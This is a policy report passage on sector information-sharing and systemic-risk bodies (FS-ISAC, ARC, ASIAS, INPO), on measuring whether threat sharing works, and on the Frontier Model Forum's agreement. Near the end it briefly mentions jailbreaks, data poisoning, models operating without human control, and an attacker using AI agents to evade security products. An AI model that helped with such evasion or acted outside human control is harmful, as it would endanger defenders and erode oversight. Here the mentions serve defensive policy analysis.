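Most reports shared through an ISAC concern attacks that have already reached someone. A bank can use them to block a particular group of hackers, but not to estimate how likely the whole payment system is to stop for a day. That risk depends on how the banks' systems connect and what they all rely on, and few ISACs try to estimate it. Large banks, airlines and nuclear power companies have each helped set up a body that comes closer to doing so. These bodies need far more revealing data than a list of addresses that attackers use.

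### Relaying a warning and modelling a risk

Some of FS-ISAC's reports are strategic rather than technical, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan* (2025), but much of the information behind them is about what attackers have done. To model the risk to a whole sector, analysts also need to know how the members themselves work.

Suppose a bank sends payments through one supplier and keeps a second in reserve. Each supplier has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, so the bank multiplies the two figures and expects both to fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But if both suppliers run their software in the same data center, and either would fail only because of trouble there, the true chance of both failing is 1% a year, a hundred times higher. If most other banks use the same two suppliers, they will all be unable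 to send payments on the same day. This shared weakness exists even if no attack ever happens, and no bank can see it in its own records. An information sharing center could discover it only if the suppliers or their customers revealed where the software runs.

In the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Building Resilience and Reducing Systemic Risk to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), a group of industry advisers recommended a general method in which analysts break a vital function, such as settling payments, into its parts, identify the organisations each part depends on, and trace the channels through which a failure could spread. The advisers thought it was too early to measure risk across several functions at once, because CISA did not yet understand each one individually.

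Analysing pooled data is harder to organise than exchanging warnings, because it can require members to share material such as a diagram of a bank's payment system, which would be useful to a thief and perhaps to a competitor. The results are also harder to check. Members can search their logs for an address named in a warning and know within hours whether the warning applied to them, while a model of a rare disaster may go untested for decades.

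### Finance: what the largest banks depend on

In 2016, eight large American banks, including Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, formed their own group, the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC). In announcing it, FS-ISAC (2016) promised deep analysis of cyber risks to the financial system as a whole.

Earlier that year, the Department of Homeland Security had told all eight banks that a cyber incident affecting their infrastructure could have catastrophic regional or national effects. In CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center*, John Carlson, FS-ISAC's chief of staff, called this designation a contributing factor in the banks' decision to work apart from FS-ISAC's other members. FSARC used FS-ISAC's infrastructure at first, but it had its own membership criteria, funding and governance. Eight more firms soon joined. In 2020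 GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that FSARC's members shared more detailed risk information than FS-ISAC's members did.

In October 2020 FS-ISAC spun FSARC out into a separate non-profit, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), which also admitted energy companies. In FS-ISAC's *FSARC to become ARC* (2020), its chief executive described ARC as a "U.S. specific" effort covering several sectors, whereas FS-ISAC had users in more than 70 countries. This difference may partly explain the split, since a global membership body would be an awkward place to discuss the weak points of American infrastructure with intelligence agencies.

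Chris Button, the ARC's director of intelligence, explained its method at a 2021 conference, according to AFCEA's *Bridging the Gap Between the IC and Private Assets of National Importance*. A risk committee examines the members' critical systems and decides which matter most. The center enters these in a risk register, and its analysts study the software and hardware each one runs on, then recommend ways to make it more resilient. Button stressed that the thing to protect is really "something that [firms] do", rather than the firms themselves. For example, the analysts might start with the overnight settlement of trades and trace every company and computer it depends on.

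The register also improves warnings. *Protecting Financial Institutions Against Cyber Threats* (Borghard, 2018) argues that intelligence agencies can't focus their collection properly unless they know which systems banks use and how the banks' networks connect. An agency might otherwise notice foreign hackers studying an obscure piece of software and not realise that many banks depend on it.

The ARC's work, as Button described it, is closer to an engineering survey than to a statistical forecast. Baker and Lee (2026) took the statistical approach in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They combined financial, economic, cyber and network data on thousands of financial institutions and technology firms into one index of the financial system's vulnerability. Other researchers can criticise their framework because it is published, whereas few people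 are able to do so for the ARC's register.

Access to the ARC's findings seems to have narrowed. In 2016 Carlson said FS-ISAC was making "a very conscious effort" to get FSARC's products to its whole membership. Citi's *2025 Public Sector Perspectives* (2025) described the ARC as sending intelligence to its own members by phone and email, with the names removed from anything they reported. The U.S. Department of the Treasury describes a controlled environment that members share with the government and other key partners. The ARC and FS-ISAC said they would keep cooperating, so small banks may still receive some findings, though they cannot know what they do not receive.

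Even this select group has not always shared freely. In 2017 FSARC began a pilot called Project Indigo, which gave anonymised threat data to US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. According to CyberScoop's *Inside ‘Project Indigo,’ the quiet info-sharing program*, Cyber Command said it had received two samples. A former official said the banks shared only data not exclusive to any one firm, and another source said they weren't yet interested in sharing at a level that would be "truly useful". The pilot was still new, and the banks may have been more open with each other than with the military.

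The government has also had trouble using this kind of analysis. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee reported in 2022 that some sectors had set up organisations to analyse systemic risk, and that officials had struggled to fit the output into their own work. The committee didn't name the ARC but must have had it in mind. Three people from JPMorgan Chase and one from Southern Company, a power company whose chief executive sat on the ARC's board, helped with the report. They had an obvious interest in blaming the government. Still, if officials duplicate the ARC's work because they can't use it, the banks are taking the risk of disclosure for less benefit than they expected.

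### Aviation: patterns in millions of flights

Airlines collect a great deal of data about their own flights. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely analyzes its planes' recorded speed, height and other measurements. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots and other employees report mistakes and hazards in their own words. According to Rosenkrans (2008), 20 American airlines had FOQA programs in 2008 and 61 had a process for acting on pilots' reports. Until that year, none had a robust way to compare its safety indicators with the rest of the industry's.

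The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, and the industry created Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007 to fill this gap. Recruitment was slow. According to the FAA's *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2020), the program faced considerable challenges and began with only a few airlines, manufacturers, and government and union representatives. The unions mattered because much of the data could get pilots into trouble. According to NBAA (2019), the business aviation association, participants by April 2019 included 47 airlines, 88 operators of business aircraft, 12 universities and five manufacturers. MITRE later counted over 165 partners from general aviation alone, which ranges from business jets to small private planes.

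MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the federal government, holds the airlines' data in de-identified form. It combines them with the FAA's own records, manufacturers' data and public sources, according to the ASIAS overview. This is useful because the sources record different things. For example, a flight recording can show that a plane came in too fast, and a pilot's report may explain that a controller had asked for a late runway change.

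The program's first completed study, which ASIAS dates to 2008, was about terrain warnings, the cockpit alarms that sound when a plane seems to be heading for the ground. An airline that finds two such alarms near the same airport in a month may reasonably blame the crews. If many airlines' alarms cluster at the same spot, the cause is more likely to be the approach route, the height that controllers assign, or the warning device's map. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, used the study to develop three safety measures against flying an airworthy plane into the ground, and began adopting them in 2009. From 2010, airlines could also compare their safety performance with an anonymous average.

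Participants accept this arrangement because there are limits on how the data may be used. The Transportation Department's inspector general said in the *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013) that MITRE must keep the data confidential and use them only for information sharing, as the program's executive board directs. NBAA calls non-punitive reporting one of the program's foundational values. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the FAA from using flight recordings collected under an airline's FAA-approved program in enforcement actions against the airline or its employees. The regulation makes an exception for criminal or deliberate acts. An airline can therefore share recordings that show a crew landing too fast without giving the FAA evidence to use against the crew.

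This protects airlines better than NERC's internal wall protects utilities, because a separate organisation holds the airlines' data. The drawback is that the FAA pays for an analysis its own inspectors can't fully use. The inspector general found in 2013 that inspectors' access to the system remained limited. An inspector might know from the pooled data that unstable landings are becoming more common, but not know which airline to visit.

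It is hard to say how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team reports that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, but most of that fall came before ASIAS had analyzed any data. Commercial flying was also very safe in later years, until January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people.

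The danger was already known, since ASIAS had started a study of midair collisions in 2008. NTSB (2026), the federal accident investigator, listed a lack of "proactive data sharing and analysis" among the failures at the FAA and the Army. Its finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review helicopter routes and available data. Investigators counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport came within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. These findings are about the FAA and the Army, and don't show that MITRE's analysts did anything wrong. But they do show that a large store of safety data can achieve little unless somebody has the job of looking for a particular hazard and the power to remove it, in this case by moving a helicopter route.

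### Nuclear power: inspections by peers

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, resulted partly from a failure to share information. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. They noticed in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo urging clearer instructions for operators, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

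The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and to analyze operating experience systematically. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States is a member.

Part of INPO's work resembles an ISAC's. Its staff screen reports of mishaps from all the plants, pick out those that could have led to a serious accident, and send the lessons to everyone. Unlike an ISAC, INPO then checks whether members have acted on them. About every two years it sends each plant a team of around twenty people, including engineers from other companies, who spend roughly two weeks watching the staff work. An operator that ignored a warning will probably have to explain why to someone who runs the same equipment at another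 company.

After the team's visit, INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes how INPO's head presented the results at the executives' annual meeting. The leader of a badly run plant had to sit among peers who knew that an accident there could close their own plants.

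Poor ratings also cost operators money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The surcharge is small compared with the cost of running a reactor, but losing the insurance would be serious.

Peer pressure took a long time to work at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management and its recovery plan, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988. INPO clearly helped to force them out, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.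 Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended heavily on the regulator's backing.

INPO's confidentiality has survived a court challenge. INPO voluntarily gave the NRC some of its reports on condition that the agency keep them private, and a public-interest group requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them because INPO did not customarily release such material to the public. The court was worried that companies would otherwise stop volunteering information. The ruling suits a body whose members must admit their mistakes, but it also means that people who live near a plant cannot find out how its peers rate it.

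### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American reactors ran much better after 1979. In 1980 a typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. Plants produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Unexpected shutdowns stress equipment and give operators a chance to make mistakes, so fewer shutdowns should mean less risk.

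It is much harder to work out how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no American plants outside INPO to compare them with. After the accident, the NRC also ordered better training and redesigned control rooms, stationed its own inspectors at the plants, and in 1980 began publishing periodic assessments of each plant's performance. A chief executive in the 1980s who replaced a weak plant manager could have been responding to INPO, to the NRC, or to investors who had read the NRC's assessment. Operators were also gaining experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s, and some of the worst-performing plants eventually closed.

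Profit is another explanation, at least for the later gains. From the late 1990s, many reactors passed from regulated monopolies to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associated deregulation and consolidation with a 10% increase in operating performance. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not get worse at the plants that changed hands, and improved on some measures. But unexpected shutdowns had already fallen steeply by the late 1990s, so market incentives can't explain most of the early progress.

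Fewer shutdowns may also be a poor guide to the risk of the worst accidents. Japan's reactors had some of the lowest rates of unexpected shutdowns in the world before the tsunami struck Fukushima in 2011. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where an earlier incident had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressure. INPO had been evaluating the plant for two decades, but neither its teams nor the NRC's inspectors had stopped the corrosion.

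INPO probably did improve safety. It spread lessons that had previously gone unshared, and it could press a company to do better than the law required, which a regulator finds difficult. But the evidence is much stronger for INPO combined with a strong regulator than for INPO alone.

### How the three compare

| | ARC | ASIAS | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to data** | Members describe their own critical systems and suppliers | Airlines supply flight recordings and employees' reports, and the FAA adds its own records | Plants report mishaps, and inspectors watch the staff at work |
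| **Who employs the analysts** | A non-profit that its members fund and govern | MITRE, with money from the FAA | A non-profit that the plant operators fund, with some staff on loan from them |
| **Who sees the results** | Members, government and selected partners | Participants see anonymous totals, and the safety measures become public | The plant, its peers and its insurer see the rating |
| **What happens to a poor performer** | The center can only recommend changes | An airline can see that it is below average, but its rivals can't | Peers apply pressure, the premium may rise, and the regulator may step in |

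INPO sees the most because its teams can inspect a plant for problems that the operator has not noticed or would rather not disclose. The ARC and MITRE depend on what members send them. MITRE is still better placed than the ARC, because a flight recorder captures a bad landing whether or not the pilot reports it, while the ARC has to learn about a bank's weak points largely from the bank.

None of the three has fully independent analysts. The ARC's board could discourage its staff from examining a system that embarrasses a large member. INPO's borrowed engineers know where to look, which an outsider might not, but they will go back to work for the companies they inspect. MITRE doesn't depend on the airlines for money, but it does depend on the FAA, so its analysts might not press hard on a hazard that the FAA itself had created, such as a badly placed helicopter route.

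The bodies also balanced candour against sanctions differently. ASIAS gave up any power to punish individual airlines and in return got data on millions of flights. INPO gives individual ratings with serious consequences, but it could do this only because operators needed insurance and wanted to stay on good terms with the NRC, so they could not realistically leave. If the ARC started grading banks in front of their rivals, the banks could tell it less.

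### What depends on the sector

Nuclear operators had unusually strong reasons to care about each other's mistakes. After Three Mile Island, another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, up to well over $100 million for each reactor. In 1979 most operators were regional monopolies, so helping another company fix its plant did not help a rival take customers.

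Airlines compete for the same passengers, but a crash can frighten people away from flying in general, and airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals. Banks have a weaker common interest, because a customer who leaves one bank after a breach will usually open an account at another. The ARC partly avoids this problem by concentrating on failures that would hurt all its members at once, such as an outage in the system that settles everyone's trades, from which no bank would gain much.

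The type of data matters too. Airlines make millions of similar flights in a few models of plane, and near misses greatly outnumber crashes, so analysts can find a dangerous pattern before anybody dies. Some hazards, such as mountains, also stay the same from one flight to the next. In finance, hackers change their methods once a bank blocks them, and a collapse of the payment system is so rare that there are hardly any near misses to count. More data from the banks would improve the ARC's map of dependencies, but would not give it statistics like the airlines' on how often things go wrong.

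INPO's practice of going back to check whether members have acted on its advice is probably the easiest feature for a founder to copy. It works without a common catastrophe or millions of observations, but members have to let the inspectors in. Nuclear operators agreed to that a few months after the worst accident in their industry's history.

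## Judging whether sharing works and how it fails

Unlike INPO, ISACs generally can't inspect their members to see whether they have acted on a warning. The figures they publish are mostly counts of members, alerts and indicators, which can be badly misleading. The federal government's automated sharing program distributed 12 million indicators in 2020, 0.8 million in 2022 and 10 million in 2024. Most of the fall happened because one participant left, and most of the recovery because another joined.

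### What to measure

An evaluator can start with the share of members that contributed anything in the past year, calculated separately for large and small members. A small credit union may have had no attack worth reporting, but a national bank that sent nothing in twelve months was almost certainly withholding information.

The time from detection to alert matters because attackers soon abandon their addresses. It helps to measure the member's delay separately from the center's. Suppose a bank finds an intrusion at 9 a.m. on Monday, its lawyers approve a report at noon on Wednesday, and the center sends the alert two hours later. The center caused only two of the 53 hours of delay, so hiring more analysts there would barely help. Agreeing in advance what members may send without a lawyer's approval might save two days.

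Anyone judging a center also needs to know how many of its alerts were new to members and led them to act. Suppose a center sends 1,000 alerts, and members already have 600 of them from a vendor. If 100 of the other 400 lead someone to search a log or block an address, one alert in ten was useful. Delivery alone is weak evidence that sharing works. On 8 March 2017 the government warned companies, including the credit bureau Equifax, about a flaw in a common piece of web software. Equifax emailed the warning to more than 400 employees the next day, but nobody repaired the vulnerable system. Hackers got in through it that May and took data on about 147 million people.

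The best measure of whether sharing works would be the number of attacks it prevents, but that is nearly impossible to observe. A firewall can count the connections it blocks, but many come from automated scans that would have failed anyway, and a determined attacker can return from another address. Comparing members with non-members doesn't solve the problem, because firms that join an ISAC probably spend more on security to begin with. They may also detect more of their breaches, which would make them look worse.

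Even after a major emergency, there may be too little data to tell whether sharing warnings helped. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of a huge number of software products, and companies and agencies around the world exchanged warnings. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and industry experts, reported in July 2022 that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The warnings may have been the reason, but the board found no authoritative source on how often attackers had used the flaw, and many organisations had not kept records of it.

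Counting shared indicators avoids these difficulties but doesn't show whether sharing works. The count may rise because attackers are more active, because one attacker is using thousands of addresses, because a member has connected a new sensor, or because the same address was reported twice.

### The first reviews

*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Dacey, 2004) gave Congress the first results of GAO's interviews with officials from all 15 ISACs that then existed. GAO asked how much of its sector each center covered, and the answers depended heavily on what the center counted. The public transit ISAC reached slightly under 5% of transit agencies, but those agencies carried 60 to 70% of passengers. FS-ISAC had about 200 members, which held 90% of the financial sector's assets. About a third of the country's 25,000 or more financial firms received its most urgent alerts, many through their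 trade associations.

Counting assets makes sense if the aim is to keep the payment system running, but customers of a small bank learn very little from it. Coverage also doesn't measure what members get. The food industry's ISAC included more than 40 trade associations but could not analyze threats, because its members were worried about privacy. GAO did not check the figures the centers supplied.

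The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials who advise the president, proposed a better measure in *Evaluation and Enhancement of Information Sharing and Analysis* (2004), a scale with five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, a center has written its policies. At the third it has put communication and response procedures into practice, at the fourth it has tested them, and at the fifth it works closely with other sectors. The scale also covers response time, from "uncertain" at the bottom to anticipating new threats at the top. A center scores higher for testing its procedures rather than for sending more alerts. But it could score well on most of the scale even if its members ignored it, so an evaluator would still need to ask members what they had done.

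### One program, two participants

The best-documented sharing program is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched in 2016 and CISA now runs. It is free and open to companies, ISACs, agencies and foreign partners, whose computers exchange indicators without anyone having to read them. The 2015 sharing law required inspectors general to review the government's sharing every two years, so there are figures for most of the program's life. The figures come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), and the indicator counts include defensive measures.

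| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing them over what The Record, quoting a 2024 audit, called "unspecified security concerns". The agency had been supplying about 9 million indicators, almost exactly the size of the drop between 2021 and 2022. Participation had already collapsed in 2021, but that barely affected the total because most participants contributed little or nothing.

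The recovery was just as fragile because it depended on one cybersecurity company, which joined in March 2024 and began passing on indicators from its customers. The company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the company probably sent the same ones to both collections and the total counted them twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, a modest rise on the year before.

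The same problem distorts the program's apparent efficiency. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. If that held in both years, each indicator cost roughly $11 in 2023 and $1.17 in 2024, even though the program had not improved tenfold.

Centers find it hard to avoid depending on a few large contributors, because some organisations see far more attacks than others. A center may not notice how dependent it is until one of them leaves. According to the audit covered in FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. It began developing one in September 2024, and a year later the inspector general still considered the work unfinished. A center could spot its dependence earlier by publishing its totals with and without its largest contributor.

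An ISAC can also fail because its sponsor leaves or its legal protection lapses. The remaining failures can happen even when a center's funding and legal protection are secure.

### Members who only listen

Many members of a sharing body receive warnings and send none, partly because of free riding. In June 2018 Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sharing indicators through AIS. The program had 155 non-federal participants at the end of 2017 and 219 a year later, so fewer than one in twenty contributed.

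Government agencies hold back too. In 2023 and 2024 the Department of Commerce generally shared indicators only when it had to, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). CISA officials told auditors that some agencies did not want to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders. Others thought they were not advanced enough to produce anything the wider community would value. Such an agency isn't really free riding, and threatening to expel it would achieve nothing, but helping it write reports might work.

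Academic work supports the general worry but offers little measurement. Mermoud, Keupp and Percia David write in *Governance Models Preferences for Security Information Sharing* that recent research shows most ISACs do not perform optimally, even with proper regulation. Their own evidence comes from asking the Swiss ISAC's members how they would like sharing to work, so it can't show how much better a center would perform under different rules.

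The usual remedy is to require contributions, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does. But members can meet a crude quota with worthless indicators, so a center that sets a quota also has to check the quality of what they submit.

### Volume without context

An address is of limited use unless a security team also knows when somebody saw it, what the attacker was trying to do, and whether blocking it would cut off real customers. CISA said that the number of indicators in its Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program rose by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020, though it could not validate the figure. But the federal agencies and companies interviewed for the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) said that most AIS indicators lacked enough context for them to act.

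The auditors blamed the system's limited functions, a shortage of staff and outside factors. Secrecy probably contributes too. When an indicator comes from a classified source, CISA's analysts remove the sensitive material before releasing the indicator, and the background that would explain it may stay classified.

Participants told CISA that they minded the volume of indicators less than the effort of finding the ones relevant to their sector. Some security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so a hospital that loads thousands of addresses from attacks on banks may have no room for the ones that threaten hospitals. In a newer version of the system, CISA started scoring each indicator based on its own opinion of the indicator's quality. Participants can use the scores to discard weak indicators before they set off false alarms.

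Nobody has published good evidence that the scores worked. When the DHS Office of Inspector General asked 135 participants for their views on AIS, only ten replied, all private organisations, and they found the service useful. Participants that had given up on it were probably less likely to reply.

Official reviews of the wider system are more favorable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that policies and actions under the 2015 sharing law had helped sharing. The joint report by the inspectors general found that sharing had improved during 2023 and 2024, and noted that agencies also share by email, in written reports and in person. But these reviews mostly checked whether agencies had followed the law. They counted an indicator as timely if it was available in real time "or as quickly as operationally possible", so even a slow agency could pass. In their 2022 audit, the DHS auditors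 judged that a sample of indicators had been adequately shared, but also reported that users found most indicators lacked the detail needed to act on them. An agency can evidently comply with the law without helping anyone much, so a founder should give more weight to what users do with the data than to compliance.

### Warnings that arrive too late

Government warnings are often slow because they start out classified. In 2004 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council complained that the need for security clearances made it harder for companies to reassign people or react to fast-moving events. A center has this problem if its members regularly read about a threat in the news before the official warning reaches them.

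One remedy was to give selected companies classified indicators directly. Through a program called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, CISA shared 13,163 of them in 2020 and 2,315 in 2023. It closed the program that December, after deciding that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than any likely successes justified. The number of company employees with active clearances through the department still rose from 1,819 in 2023 to 1,991 in 2024, so an increase in clearances doesn't show that companies are receiving more classified indicators.

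CISA has since relied on unclassified sharing, and it planned to make the useful parts of secret reports easier to declassify. This gets warnings out faster but removes context, so a center may end up with the previous failure instead. The FBI partly addresses this in some operations by giving a company's staff short-term access to classified information after a shortened background check, so they can see the context when they need it.

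AI makes delays in sharing more harmful. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker who used several AI agents to test malicious programs against different security products and refine ways of evading them. If attackers can alter their programs this easily, a file signature may be useless within hours. Several experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders, and GAO included better sharing among 16 policy options. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but the attack is a good reason to take it seriously.

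### Firms too small to act

Small organisations often can't afford to join a center, and those that do join may have nobody to read the alerts. In 2004 the water industry's ISAC had at most 300 member utilities, while the country had about 170,000 public water systems. Its fees started at $750 a year. The Environmental Protection Agency gave it $2 million that year, partly to bring in smaller utilities. FS-ISAC introduced a free tier for basic alerts.

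Cheaper membership doesn't give members the staff they lack. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a small water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They targeted devices that were exposed to the internet and often still had the manufacturer's default password. In a similar attack, which GAO dates to February 2026, an unskilled attacker used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. A list of hostile addresses would have been a poor defence against either attack, because the next attacker could use a different address.

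A center can see this failure when many members receive every alert but never open one. It should probably do the work for these members itself, as the MS-ISAC does when it automatically blocks malicious websites for local governments. It could also send fewer alerts and use the time saved to help members change their passwords.

### Leaks

A leak is often hard to trace because it may have come from any recipient or from the original source. Microsoft had an unusually clear case in 2012. Under its Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its products shortly before releasing fixes, so they can prepare defences for their customers. That March, within days of Microsoft fixing a serious Windows flaw, sample attack code appeared on a Chinese website. The researcher who had discovered the flaw recognised his own data in the code, and Microsoft said the code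 seemed to match what it had given its partners.

In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement, and tightened its controls. In 2025, after hackers attacked Microsoft's SharePoint servers, the company investigated whether the program had leaked again and stopped giving some Chinese firms sample attack code. Expelling one member could not make the others trustworthy. Sharing less was a stronger remedy, although it also left honest firms with less to work with.

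A center that circulates information about unrepaired flaws runs the same risk as the program, even though the program isn't an ISAC. The center could make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different copy.

### Paying twice for the same warning

In 2004 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council found that many organisations had not joined an ISAC and that some relied on commercial services instead. A center can test for duplication by checking how many of its indicators were already in its members' other sources when it sent them.

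*Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who built a public list of malicious websites during the pandemic. Existing services had already identified 58.4% of the sites when the coalition listed them. Much of the overlap came from the coalition's own quality check, which accepted a site only if enough existing security services had flagged it. The check kept out false alarms, but also many of the new sites that volunteers had found. Existing services had identified only 25.1% of the listed sites related to COVID-19, the coalition's original focus, but COVID-19 sites made up less than 4% of the list.

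The finding suggests that a center adds most when it sticks to a subject its members know better than anyone else. It also shows that checking reports against commercial databases involves a trade-off, because a truly new warning won't be in any of them.

*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) found little overlap between the indicators of two leading vendors. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4.0%. If each vendor sees such a small part of the activity, a center can easily add something. The customers interviewed for the paper cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time, so a center might serve its members better by explaining a few attacks than by listing thousands of addresses.

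### Calls, exercises and crises

Defenders of ISACs reply, with some justification, that indicator counts miss much of what members value. JPMorgan's short list of addresses was useful to its peers but would have barely changed a yearly total. By 2004 FS-ISAC could organise a conference call within an hour of notifying its members of a crisis. People on such a call can ask questions, correct mistakes and agree on what to do, none of which passes through an automated feed.

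Large companies also put their own resources into this kind of cooperation. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which aims to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that some operators had lost faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them. The companies' investment suggests that they value planning together, but it may also mean that they found the existing arrangements inadequate.

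Exercises can test the defenders' claim. NERC has run one for the electricity industry, GridEx, every two years since 2011. In 2004, DHS agreed to pay for exercises at several ISACs, including one at FS-ISAC that cost $250,000. The first national exercise with published results was Cyber Storm, which DHS ran in February 2006. More than 100 companies, agencies and associations responded to simulated attacks on energy, transport and communications.

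The department's report found that participants generally coped with a single attack, but when several came at once, they treated most as separate events and had trouble assembling an overall picture across sectors. Assembling that picture is the main reason for a center to have analysts. The defenders are right that an exercise can reveal what counting indicators would not, but this one revealed a weakness. GAO reported in 2008 that DHS had finished about two-thirds of the improvements it had planned after the exercise.

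Cyber Storm is weak evidence about real attacks. The players knew it was a drill, and the department that organised it also wrote the report. It was also a single exercise, and later ones are hard to compare with it if each uses a new scenario and a different definition of success. The FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues for shared exercise criteria, so that agencies and companies can prove they can act on threat intelligence together.

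An ISAC could run a small test of this kind every year. It could plant a harmless trace in the logs of 20 of its 100 members, with permission from their security chiefs, and give one of the 20 a matching address to report. The center would then time how long the alert took to go out and count how many of the other 19 searched their logs and found the trace. If only five found it within a day, the center would know that most of its members weren't using its alerts, however many it had sent. Keeping the same rules each year would show whether the results were improving.

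## What already exists for AI developers

The frontier developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit through which they can warn each other privately. In March 2025 they signed an agreement on what they may share. New laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and since July 2025 the White House has proposed or started several other arrangements. Some of these overlap, and some are only plans.

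### The Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. The members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year deciding what the firms could tell each other, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before the information-sharing agreement was ready, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen.

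The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data a model learns from. The second is information on threats from people who try to break into or tamper with models, including the indicators that ISACs exchange. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human control.

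FS-ISAC has no real equivalent of that last category, because a bank that warns other banks about hackers is not describing its own products. Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. Other developers would want to know so they could test their own models for the same ability. But they would also learn from the warning how advanced the model is, and perhaps that it will soon be on sale. This category probably carries the most commercial and legal risk of the three, so members have the most reason to use it sparingly.

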